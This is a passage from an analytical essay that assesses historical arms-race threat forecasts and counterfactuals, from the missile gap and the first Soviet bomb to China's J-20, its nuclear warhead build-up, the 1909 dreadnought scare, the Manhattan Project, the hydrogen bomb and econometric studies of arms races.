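*Foreign Policy* magazine printed three replies alongside *Rivals, but No "Race"*, the second part of Wohlstetter's article. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, accused him of attacking a straw man, because no serious analyst believed that the United States always overestimated the threat. They also objected that he had counted only launchers and bombers. Over the same years, officials had expected the Soviets to field accurate missiles with multiple warheads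 sooner than they did. In 1967 McNamara said that China might test a long-range missile within the year, which helped to justify an American missile defence. China did not test one until 1973.

Paul Nitze was friendlier to Wohlstetter but cited the largest overestimate. He recalled a forecast that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range anti-missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. They had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

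These replies limit Wohlstetter's finding without overturning it. He showed that officials badly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, but not that they underestimated the threat as a whole. Nor did he claim a general rule, since he thought officials sometimes guess too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly. Halperin and Stone suggested a more useful pattern: Americans are slow to believe that a rival can make a technical breakthrough, then too quick to assume that it can mass-produce the result, and then surprised by how long production continues.

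### Would more weapons have helped?

If officials underestimated a threat, premise 1 or 2 was stronger than they thought. It does not follow that a larger programme would have prevented any harm or been worth the money, though people who cite past surprises often assume that it does.

Wohlstetter himself gave examples of how loosely threat forecasts and military spending are connected. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because the studies behind them assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not matter before the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast would have been more frightening, but it would have been a reason to spend less on these defences. McNamara later refused to build a thick missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviets to have enough missiles to overwhelm it.

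The columnist Joseph Alsop, in another of the replies, argued for spending anyway. He reported that in October 1960 about 30 per cent of intelligence opinion still feared a missile gap, and concluded that President Eisenhower had accepted a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. That conclusion was mistaken, because a missile gap would have led to destruction only if the Soviets had also decided to attack and the attack had succeeded.

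The same test applies to the Soviet build-up that McNamara failed to predict. With a correct forecast, he might have bought more than 1,000 Minutemen, and the United States might have kept its lead in launchers for a few more years. But it already had missile submarines that the Soviets could not find, so the forecast would have been a better argument for protecting American missiles or starting arms talks sooner than for matching the Soviet total.

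### The first Soviet bomb

In July 1949 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably have one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test on 3 September, but a CIA paper dated 20 September repeated the July estimate. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

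The analysts knew too little about Soviet uranium supplies and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the American project, had made a better forecast in September 1944, when they warned the secretary of war that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

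A larger bomb programme would probably not have helped. The United States had well over 100 atomic bombs by the time of the first Soviet test, and having more would not have stopped Soviet scientists from finishing theirs. Earlier warning might have mattered more for conventional forces, since Washington was relying on its nuclear monopoly to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The modest programme that flew air filters around the Pacific clearly did help, because without it Washington might not have known about the test for months. The surprise also led to a rushed decision on the hydrogen bomb, but whether that was wise is a separate question.

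### A secret programme after a treaty

The West misjudged the Soviet biological weapons programme even more badly, because the gap was enormous and hardly anyone saw its size. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His officials thought biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones, and in 1972 the United States signed a convention that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. No one published a numerical forecast of Soviet cheating. The mistake was to assume that Moscow would see as little use for the weapons as Washington did.

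The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and within about two years it was expanding its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The work eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the convention. But the scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

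This case is a good reason to distrust treaties without inspections and to avoid treating a lack of evidence as evidence of restraint. It is much weaker support for a matching programme. American anthrax bombs would have broken the convention without protecting anyone from Soviet ones, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Vaccines, antibiotics and a right to inspect laboratories would have been more useful. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and the Soviets went on to develop smallpox as a weapon.

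Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said after he defected in 1992 that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. He stopped believing this when he toured the old American sites in December 1991. If his account is right, a real American programme would have confirmed what the Soviets already feared.

### The F-22 and the J-20

In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended production of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, at 187 aircraft. The Air Force had once wanted 381. In a speech in Chicago that July, Gates defended the decision by predicting that China would have no "fifth-generation" fighters (which combine stealth with advanced sensors) in 2020 and only a handful in 2025, when the United States would have about 1,700.

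China's J-20 fighter first flew in January 2011, while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was visiting Beijing. On the way there, he had conceded that China might be further ahead with the aircraft than American intelligence had predicted. The J-20 entered service in 2017 and joined combat units the next year. By 2025, outside estimates of the fleet ranged from just over 200 to more than 300.

The forecast was wrong by at least three years, and the number for 2025 was wrong by a wide margin. In November 2009 General He Weirong, deputy commander of the Chinese air force, said on state television that the new fighter would be in service in eight to ten years, which proved accurate. American analysts could reasonably have discounted his statement as a boast, as they should have discounted Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages.

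Gates was also wrong about how many fifth-generation fighters the United States would have by 2020. He expected nearly 1,100, but delays to the F-35, the cheaper aircraft he was relying on, left the country with roughly 600. The shortfall was about ten times the size of China's J-20 fleet at the time.

More F-22s would certainly have narrowed the gap, but it is less clear that they were the best use of the money. In a war over Taiwan, F-22s would need tankers and airfields within reach of Chinese missiles, and extra fighters would not protect those airfields. In 2017 the Air Force told Congress that building another 194 would cost about $50 billion, and the Air Force chose not to build them. The J-20 is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that a rival is far behind, but advocates of the F-22 still have to show that buying more would have been better than spending the money on something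 else.

### Chinese warheads since 2020

The Pentagon reports to Congress on China's forces every year, so its forecasts are easy to follow.

| Edition | Chinese warheads, as then estimated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| 2021 | Not given | Up to 700 by 2027, at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
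| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The first forecast was far too low. Masterson and Bugos (2020), in *Pentagon Warns of Chinese Nuclear Development*, noted that it was less alarming than what some Trump administration officials were saying. Independent analysts also made a low forecast. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report*, they expected fewer than 500 warheads by about 2030 and saw no evidence that China wanted parity with the United States. China apparently passed 500 in 2023. Some of the apparent growth may be a correction of an earlier undercount, since those analysts thought China already had about 300 warheads in 2020, but even from 300 the stockpile doubled in about four years.

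The Pentagon sharply raised its forecast of China's nuclear expansion in 2021 (Axios, *Pentagon sharply raises estimate of China's nuclear expansion*, 2021). Earlier that year, researchers outside government had found three fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs. The fields have room for up to 320 launchers, according to Korda's *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026).

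It is too early to say whether the higher forecast was right. The latest edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) states that production slowed in 2024 but that China is still on track for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how a slower rate can produce what the report calls a massive expansion. Korda finds 1,000 by 2030 increasingly plausible, but notes that the forecast of 1,500 by 2035 has not appeared since 2022.

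Newer estimates suggest that the slowdown continued. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in July. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated 620, according to Choi (2026), in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. These estimates confirm each other less than they seem to, because Kristensen and Korda also work on SIPRI's figures, and nobody outside China can count the warheads directly. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that SIPRI thinks China added only about 20 in 2025. China would have to add about 75 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, which is still below its average from 2020 to 2024 on the Pentagon's figures.

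President Trump went much further in November 2026, saying that China would catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons within ten years (Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*). The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, so China would need to add about 300 a year, three times its fastest recent pace.

If Zhang (2026) is right in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, a larger American arsenal would probably not have prevented the build-up. He argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized their force according to which country they saw as the main adversary, once the Soviet Union and now the United States. More American weapons would hardly have changed that judgement, and might have reinforced it. Zhang's argument also gives little support to the view that American restraint alone would have kept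 the Chinese force small.

### What a fair error rate would need

False alarms are better documented than accurate forecasts, because auditors and historians study the weapons that false alarms help to pay for. When a rival is forecast to build 300 missiles and does so, historians have little reason to write about the forecast.

Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 100 forecasts 60 are about right, 20 are too high and 20 are too low. If historians write about 80 per cent of the high ones, 40 per cent of the low ones and 5 per cent of the accurate ones, their readers will see 16 false alarms, 8 surprises and 3 successes. False alarms will seem to make up about 60 per cent of all forecasts instead of 20 per cent. Similar selection surely explains why everyone in the field knows about the missile gap and far fewer people know about Bush and Conant's warning. Famous surprises are also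 a biased sample, since nobody would list the Soviet bomb of 1949 if it had arrived when forecast.

Some warnings also look false because they prompted action that averted the threat. Nitze argued that the Soviets gave up their short-range missile interceptors because new American multiple-warhead missiles would have made them useless. If he was right, the high forecast proved wrong partly because the United States responded to it, and it would be unfair to count it as a plain error.

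Calculating a fair error rate would require a complete list of forecasts, drawn up before anyone knew the results, each with a quantity, a date and a probability. The list would have to include forecasts that a rival would not build something, such as Gates's mistaken one, and count repeated forecasts of the same build-up only once. Programmes that nobody forecast would be the hardest to account for. The Soviet biological programme, for example, would hardly appear in any list of predictions, however carefully they were scored.

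Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reprints two official reviews. The first, from February 1976, covers ten years of National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet strategic forces. The reviewers concluded that the agencies were good at identifying a new weapon once testing began but had missed the scale of the missile build-up in the mid-1960s. The agencies had also overestimated Soviet missile defences. They had overstated the threat to the Minuteman silos by expecting accurate missiles too soon, and understated it by expecting too few warheads. They had been about right on the threats to American bombers and submarines, though few histories mention those two forecasts.

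The second review, written at the CIA in 1989, gives figures for how accurate the forecasts were. Of 17 Soviet weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, ten arrived later than predicted, six on time and one earlier. Every estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would replace more than 90 per cent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but they replaced under 60 per cent. Forecasts of the total number of warheads were accurate for much of the 1970s, partly because two errors happened to offset each other. The agencies expected too many new missiles, but only about half the actual number of warheads on each submarine missile.

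The agencies expected ten of the 17 systems too early and one too late. That is a real bias, and it supports the critics of the window of vulnerability. But it covers only one kind of forecast in one period, and Wohlstetter found the opposite bias, towards underestimation, in forecasts of launcher numbers in the 1960s. The 17 systems also include only weapons the agencies had predicted, so any that took them by surprise are missing. No official review in Garthoff's collection gives a general error rate, and a single figure would mean little because the direction of the error changes with the decade and with what the analysts are counting.

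The 1989 reviewers recommended that every year the agencies score all the forecasts they had made over the previous ten. They warned that checking only last year's forecast can hide a persistent mistake. The Pentagon's China reports fall well short of this standard. In the 2025 edition, officials write that in 2020 they expected the stockpile to "double", but they had said "at least double". They do not mention the forecast of up to 700 warheads by 2027, which will be due for checking next year.

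## Three counterfactual histories

Whether a weapon turned out to be necessary depends on what would have happened without it. Historians have long debated this question for Britain's battleship orders of 1909, the American atomic bomb and the American hydrogen bomb.

The usual method is to change one decision, keep everything already settled at the time, and work forward. The new decision has to be one that the people in office could have made, and ideally one that somebody proposed to them. Everyone must then be free to react. If President Truman turns down the hydrogen bomb in 1950, we can't assume that his successor would do nothing when the Soviet Union tests a much bigger weapon in 1953. We also can't let anyone act on facts that came out later. The first year after the change is easier to reconstruct than the fifth, because each step adds a guess. A sensible precaution is to work out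 one likely path and one bad one, then ask whether the country could have lived with the bad one.

### Eight battleships

HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, so navies compared their strength by counting dreadnoughts. Germany had ten in the spring of 1912. Its published timetable had implied 13 by then, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Early in 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had decided that 17 were likely and 21 possible, when Britain would have 18. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, had warned of 25, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*.

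The Admiralty had good intelligence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships from the next year's programme, and the British naval attaché confirmed the story. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms firm Vickers, went to Danzig to check. The shipyard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice outside and saw work under way on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. Officials distrusted another informant, H. H. Mulliner, because his company made naval guns. They trusted Dawson, a former naval officer, although Vickers also stood to profit from new ships.

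At the end of March Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done it to get a better price. British officials had assumed that ships begun early would be finished early, and that German yards could complete one in little more than two years. The yards took 36 to 40 months, partly because a single combine made nearly all the armour and delivered it late. The outgoing attaché later said he had given the Admiralty a harmless explanation in August 1908, when he told it that the Germans were starting ships early to keep idle shipyards busy.

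The First Lord of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, wanted six ships. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who were then trying to hold down military spending, offered four. The cabinet settled on four at once and the power to order four more. In Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, an MP reminded McKenna that the prime minister had said the government was taking this power only because Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912. Thirteen days after that forecast, on 29 March 1909, McKenna told Parliament that Germany would not have even 13 ships until the end of 1912, as he recalled in another answer in Hansard (1911). In July the government ordered the extra four anyway, citing the battleships that Austria-Hungary and Italy were planning.

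Defenders of the eight ships reply that Britain needed them in 1914. Weapons and Warfare lists 20 completed dreadnoughts for Britain that year and 13 for Germany, apparently leaving out battle cruisers, which were faster but less heavily armoured. Six of the eight ships were battleships, so without them Britain would have had 14 to Germany's 13. That lead would have been uncomfortably narrow, especially in the autumn, when a mine sank one British dreadnought and others were under repair.

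But nobody in the cabinet proposed ordering no ships. The choice was between four and eight, and the extra four included three battleships. Without those three, Britain would still have had 17 battleships to Germany's 13, even if it had ordered no replacements in the next three years. It could have ordered replacements, since Lloyd George and Churchill had suggested considering two more ships in 1910. The Admiralty reckoned that British yards delivered a battleship two years after the order, so one ordered in the spring of 1912 would have been ready for the war. Only about three of the eight ships were ready by the spring of 1912, the date of the supposed danger.

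The weak point in this alternative history is that a Liberal government might not have ordered the replacements without a scare. It had cut the number of large ships it started from three in 1906 to two in 1907, while Germany went from three to four, so British restraint was not producing German restraint. The extra ships were unnecessary for 1912 but may have been useful insurance for 1914. Churchill, who had opposed them, was running the Admiralty by then and was glad to have them.

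### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which advocates of a crash programme in AI now invoke, began as a race with Germany. HistoryNet lists the reasons to fear a German bomb. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, which made a chain reaction possible, and had started uranium research two years before the Americans. After Allied commandos and bombers attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly repaired it. Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the German government.

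According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme. The United States was starting one at almost the same time, and by the end of 1945 had spent about $2 billion on it, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, mostly on plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium.

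Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the British could have averted the bomb project. By the summer of 1942 they knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, at least one of them academic, which suggested that the work was still experimental, but they did not tell the Americans. This was weak evidence for calling off a bomb project, because American work was also going on in universities in 1942, and that December Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor under the stands of a sports field in Chicago. Preston (2017) concludes that the Allies did not learn there was no threat until shortly before Germany's surrender, and that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them on.

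In the autumn of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, created a unit called Alsos to find out what the Germans had achieved in nuclear research. Its scientists and soldiers followed close behind the Allied armies. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading nuclear scientists. The scientists captured there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, found a large collection of their papers and concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

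The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, warns against looking for a single date when the Allies "knew", because people can know that a rival is working on reactors without knowing what the reactors are for. Groves wanted more proof than Strasbourg had supplied, and he got it in the spring of 1945, when Alsos captured most of the main German scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of documents (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Alsos Mission*, 2014). Alsos also found the Germans' last reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

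The British held ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. The New York Review of Books published an edited transcript of their reactions to Hiroshima. Several of them, including Heisenberg, did not believe the news at first, and that evening he spoke of needing about a ton of uranium-235, many times more than a bomb requires. One colleague suggested that they had failed because they had not really wanted to succeed, but Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover fission, did not believe him. Historians still argue about that exchange, but either way the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

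Work at Los Alamos continued because there was another war to win. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The plants were built or nearly built, and some officials were thinking about the advantage a bomb would give them over the Soviet Union. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that, since the Germans had no bomb, the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception in leaving Los Alamos, at the end of 1944, because the German danger had passed. Wellerstein notes in Restricted Data that very little debate took place before Hiroshima, and that most of the agonising came afterwards.

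This section changes two decisions. Suppose first that Roosevelt had allowed only small-scale research in 1942. Germany would still have surrendered in May 1945 without having built a bomb, so in hindsight the Manhattan Project was unnecessary as a defence against Germany. The project was reasonable at the time, because a German bomb could have decided the war. But Premise 4 was already doubtful, since an American bomb that was ready in July 1945 could not have stopped Germany from using one in 1944. Sabotage offered earlier protection at a tiny fraction of the cost, though nobody could be sure it would work.

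If Roosevelt had stopped the project in November 1944, after Strasbourg, he would have abandoned a nearly finished weapon in the middle of a war with Japan, which is much harder to believe. The effect would have depended on whether Japan would have surrendered about as soon without the bomb, once the Soviet Union attacked it, and historians remain divided on that. The project's value in 1945 therefore depends on a question about Japan that played no part in the decision to start it.

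### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started a secret argument in Washington about a much more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In the proposed hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a fission bomb would set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and the explosion could be almost as large as the designers liked. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted one for years. He and his allies said that the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, and that without it the United States would be a second-class power.

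The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quoted much of the committee's newly declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* in 1975. All eight members who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 opposed an all-out effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super outright, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge, and expected to be able to detect a test by any country that broke it.

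The committee did not count on Soviet goodwill. Its members wrote that building the Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate adequately with atomic bombs. They wanted more atomic bombs, including small ones for the battlefield. They also supported research on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

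Truman ordered work on the Super at the end of January 1950. The list below gives the main tests, with yields in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). Most of the details come from York and from Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb and whose history, *The Race Accelerates*, is based on Soviet records.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
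| August 1949 | USSR | Joe 1 | About 20 kilotons | Fission |
| May 1951 | US | George | 225 kilotons | Fission bomb igniting a little fusion fuel |
| May 1951 | US | Item | 45 kilotons | Boosted fission |
| 1 November 1952 | US | Mike | 10 megatons | First superbomb, over 50 tons in weight |
| November 1952 | US | King | 500 kilotons | Fission |
| 12 August 1953 | USSR | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Part fusion, deliverable by aircraft |
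| 1 March 1954 | US | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb adaptable for aircraft |
| 6 November 1955 | USSR | RDS-27 | About 250 kilotons | Version of Joe 4 without tritium |
| 22 November 1955 | USSR | RDS-37 | About 1.6 megatons | First Soviet superbomb, dropped from an aircraft |

Defenders of Truman's decision often said that the Soviets had been only ten months behind, counting from Mike to Joe 4. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) objects that Joe 4 was a big boosted fission bomb. The Soviets tested their equivalent of Mike three years after the American test.

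York changed Truman's decision and assumed that the Soviets would carry on as before. In his alternative histories, the United States still improves its fission bombs and tests King by November 1952 at the latest, so Joe 4 only brings the Soviet Union level with it. The Americans can tell from the Soviet test that fusion was involved, and they start a crash programme with better computers and more basic research than they had in 1950. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike. At that pace, a crash programme started after Joe 4 would reach the same point in the spring of 1956, but York thought the Americans might get there by September 1955.

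In the worst case that York found plausible, the Soviets test their superbomb in November 1955, as they really did. The two countries then have working designs within months of each other, but the gap hardly matters because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes years. In the case he found most likely, the Soviets do not succeed until 1957 or 1958 because, without the Mike test to observe, they have less reason to look for a better design. York also saw a small chance that, with neither side hurrying, Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have agreed to limit the weapon.

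The United States had a large margin of safety in either case. Restricted Data puts the 1955 fission stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones. The bombs also differed less in destructive power than their yields suggest. The area that blast destroys grows roughly with yield to the two-thirds power, so Mike, with 20 times King's yield, would have devastated about seven times the area.

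### Could the Americans have caught up on time?

Wellerstein is broadly persuaded, but he points to the hardest step in York's timetable, which was finding the design that made superbombs possible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it in early 1951, while Teller's colleagues were preparing the George test, a response to the first Soviet bomb. Without the crash programme, Teller and Ulam might not have found the design, and a later team might have taken longer.

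Experts at the time disagreed about how lucky the discovery had been. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes secret assessments from 1952. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, called the discovery largely accidental, while Teller called it a slight modification of 1946 ideas. If Bethe was right, York could not assume that the Americans would repeat it on schedule, but the Soviets could not rely on such luck either. If Teller was right, both countries would probably have found the design fairly soon.

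Soviet records support York's view that the American tests helped the Soviets. After Mike, the police chief Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, ordered an all-out effort on the bomb that became Joe 4. The scientists still put much of their work into two designs that led nowhere. Bravo then convinced them that an effective method existed, and they concluded by elimination that it had to be a two-stage bomb. In March and April 1954 they worked out how to build one. An article from 1990, republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argues that Mike's fallout may have revealed the secret directly, though Soviet scientists later said they had bungled the analysis.

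But the Soviets were closer than York knew. In January 1954, before Bravo, Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb. They noted that more than half of the first stage's energy starts out as radiation, and missed only the idea of using that radiation to compress the second stage. Klaus Fuchs had described compression by radiation in material he gave the Soviets in 1948. The delay York described, until 1957 or 1958, is possible, but a shorter one seems at least as likely. His worst case may also have been too optimistic, since someone in Moscow could have recognised the value of Fuchs's idea years earlier.

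### Sakharov's testimony

Sakharov, who later became a leading dissident, was asked to join the Soviet hydrogen bomb work in June 1948, about 19 months before Truman's decision. He wrote in 1989, in a passage that Gorelik translates, that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up for anything. He believed they would have seen an American halt as a trick or as a sign of "stupidity or weakness", and continued either way. He thought this strongly supported Teller's position. Von Hippel (2017) notes that Sakharov, like his American counterparts, had justified his own work by the danger of the other side having a monopoly.

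Sakharov was not present when Stalin made his decisions, and he was writing forty years later. But the records support his main point, because they show Soviet work on two hydrogen bomb designs before Truman ordered anything. They also show that the American decision had an effect. Within four days of Truman's directive, a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up the work, and the government set deadlines for it in February.

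York's safety argument still holds despite this testimony, because he had assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint. Even if they had tried hard to exploit an American pause, they might not have gained much time, since in 1953 their designers lacked the right idea more than they lacked money or orders. If they had found it early and led for two years, they would still have faced thousands of American fission bombs.

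The testimony is stronger evidence against the committee's hope of limiting the weapon by setting an example. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would almost certainly have failed under Stalin. The small chance York saw of a later agreement is harder to dismiss, because Stalin died in March 1953 and Khrushchev observed a joint moratorium on testing for some years. But when Sakharov urged him in 1961 to keep the moratorium, Khrushchev replied that he had to test to show that the Americans could not intimidate him.

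Waiting would therefore have been fairly safe, but it would have achieved less than the committee hoped. Its surest benefit, which did not depend on Soviet goodwill, was that without Mike and Bravo, Soviet scientists would have had no proof that a superbomb could work. This fits York's wider complaint, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), that American policy sped up the technological race more than American security required.

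Truman had none of the Soviet records. As late as 1954, Bethe thought it as reasonable to believe that the Soviets had started a hydrogen bomb programme by 1949 as to believe that they had not. Truman's order was a defensible precaution, but its advocates were wrong to say that anything less would amount to surrender.

### When the first reason disappears

Each alarm had some basis in fact. German shipyards had started work early, German physicists were studying uranium, and the Soviets did want a hydrogen bomb. The mistakes were about how fast or how far the rival would go. The danger of waiting to find out varied a great deal. In 1950 the United States could detect a Soviet test, already had a large arsenal, and could probably catch up before the Soviets had many hydrogen bombs. In 1909 Britain could watch German battleships being built over three years. In 1942 the Americans had no such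 protection, because the first clear sign of a German bomb might have been the destruction of London. The case for starting at once was therefore strongest for the Manhattan Project, even though Germany was about to drop out of the race.

All three programmes also acquired new reasons as they went on. Austria-Hungary and Italy replaced Germany as the reason for the extra battleships, and Japan replaced Germany as the target for the bomb. The Soviet threat remained the reason for the hydrogen bomb, but the elegance of the design found in 1951 weakened the opposition. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that he could not imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known about the design in 1949.

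Suppose a project will cost $2 billion, and its managers have spent $1.5 billion when they learn that the rival has given up. Cancelling it saves only $500 million, so it is worth finishing for any purpose worth more than that, even one that would not have justified spending $2 billion. A government that wants to base its decision on the original threat has to check that threat while most of the money is unspent. Groves did not set up Alsos until the autumn of 1943, and the mission took another year to reach Strasbourg.

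## Statistics on whether rivals respond and whether races end in war

Historians have only one case from which to judge how the Soviet Union would have reacted if Truman had turned down the hydrogen bomb. Social scientists have tried to learn more by comparing many years of military budgets or many pairs of rivals. They have mostly asked whether rivals respond to each other's arming, which matters for premise 5, and whether build-ups make war more likely, which matters for premises 4 and 5.

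### Do budgets respond to each other?

Richardson's equations treat arms levels as changing continuously, but governments set budgets once a year. Economists therefore estimate a yearly version:

change in x this year = k × (y last year) − a × (x last year) + g + e

Here x and y are the two countries' military spending, and e stands for everything else that affected the budget that year. The economist takes several decades of budgets and calculates which values of k, a and g fit them best. If k is clearly above zero, the first country tended to spend more when its rival had been spending more. A k of 0.1 would mean that an extra $1 billion in the rival's budget adds $100 million to the first country's next budget.

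The economist has to make many choices first. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, lists several, including whether to measure spending in money or as a share of the economy, which exchange rate to use, and how many years to allow for a response. An economist can keep changing these choices until the result confirms what he already believed. A finding of no response is also hard to interpret, because the countries may have been reacting to each other on a different schedule from the one he assumed.

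Two budgets that rise together may be unrelated. If two countries each spend 4 per cent of national income on defence and both economies grow by 5 per cent a year, their budgets will rise at almost the same rate for decades, even if neither government responds to the other. Smith adds that arms industries lobbying at home, or a third country that frightens both, can produce the same pattern. Testing whether an unexpected jump in one budget leads to a jump in the other is more informative, but governments also act on forecasts. If Pakistan hears of an Indian plan and raises its own budget first, India will appear in the figures to be responding to Pakistan.

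The standard survey of this work is Dunne and Smith (2007), *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. According to Smith, it found only limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. The best case was India and Pakistan, whose spending in constant dollars fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear, possibly because each then had less need to match the other's conventional forces, though the budgets alone can't confirm that. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that decades of research on Greece and Turkey have found signs that Greece reacted to Turkish spending between 1960 and the mid-1980s, but little else.

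The results for the United States and the Soviet Union are ambiguous and change with the form of the equation. One reason is that nobody outside Moscow had a reliable Soviet budget. The CIA's best-known figures estimated what the Soviet forces would have cost in dollars, with Soviet soldiers priced at American rates of pay. A pay rise for American troops therefore raised the estimates of Soviet spending too, which could look like a Soviet reaction in a regression. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2024) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error in military spending data generally threaten the validity of existing findings.

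Costlow (2021), in *The Missile Defense "Arms Race" Myth*, cites a US government study of the Cold War arsenals whose researchers had full access to intelligence. They found that the facts did not support the idea that either side built strategic forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. This finding is modest, since a response can be partial or come five years later. Britain, for example, had an explicit policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. A government may also respond to one weapon with a quite different one, which comparisons of total budgets tend to miss.

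### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. Thielmann (2020), in *Increasing Nuclear Threats through Strategic Missile Defense*, writes that the Nixon administration put several warheads on each American missile partly to be sure of overwhelming Soviet defences. If an interceptor can stop at most one warhead, the defender needs at least three to stop a missile carrying three warheads. The Americans were responding largely to the inflated forecast of Soviet interceptors that Nitze later recalled.

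But Soviet defences were only part of the reason. Multiple warheads also let the United States cover more targets without buying more missiles, which alone made them attractive. The United States kept adding warheads after a 1972 treaty limited Soviet defences to 200 interceptors, so the programme did not depend on those defences.

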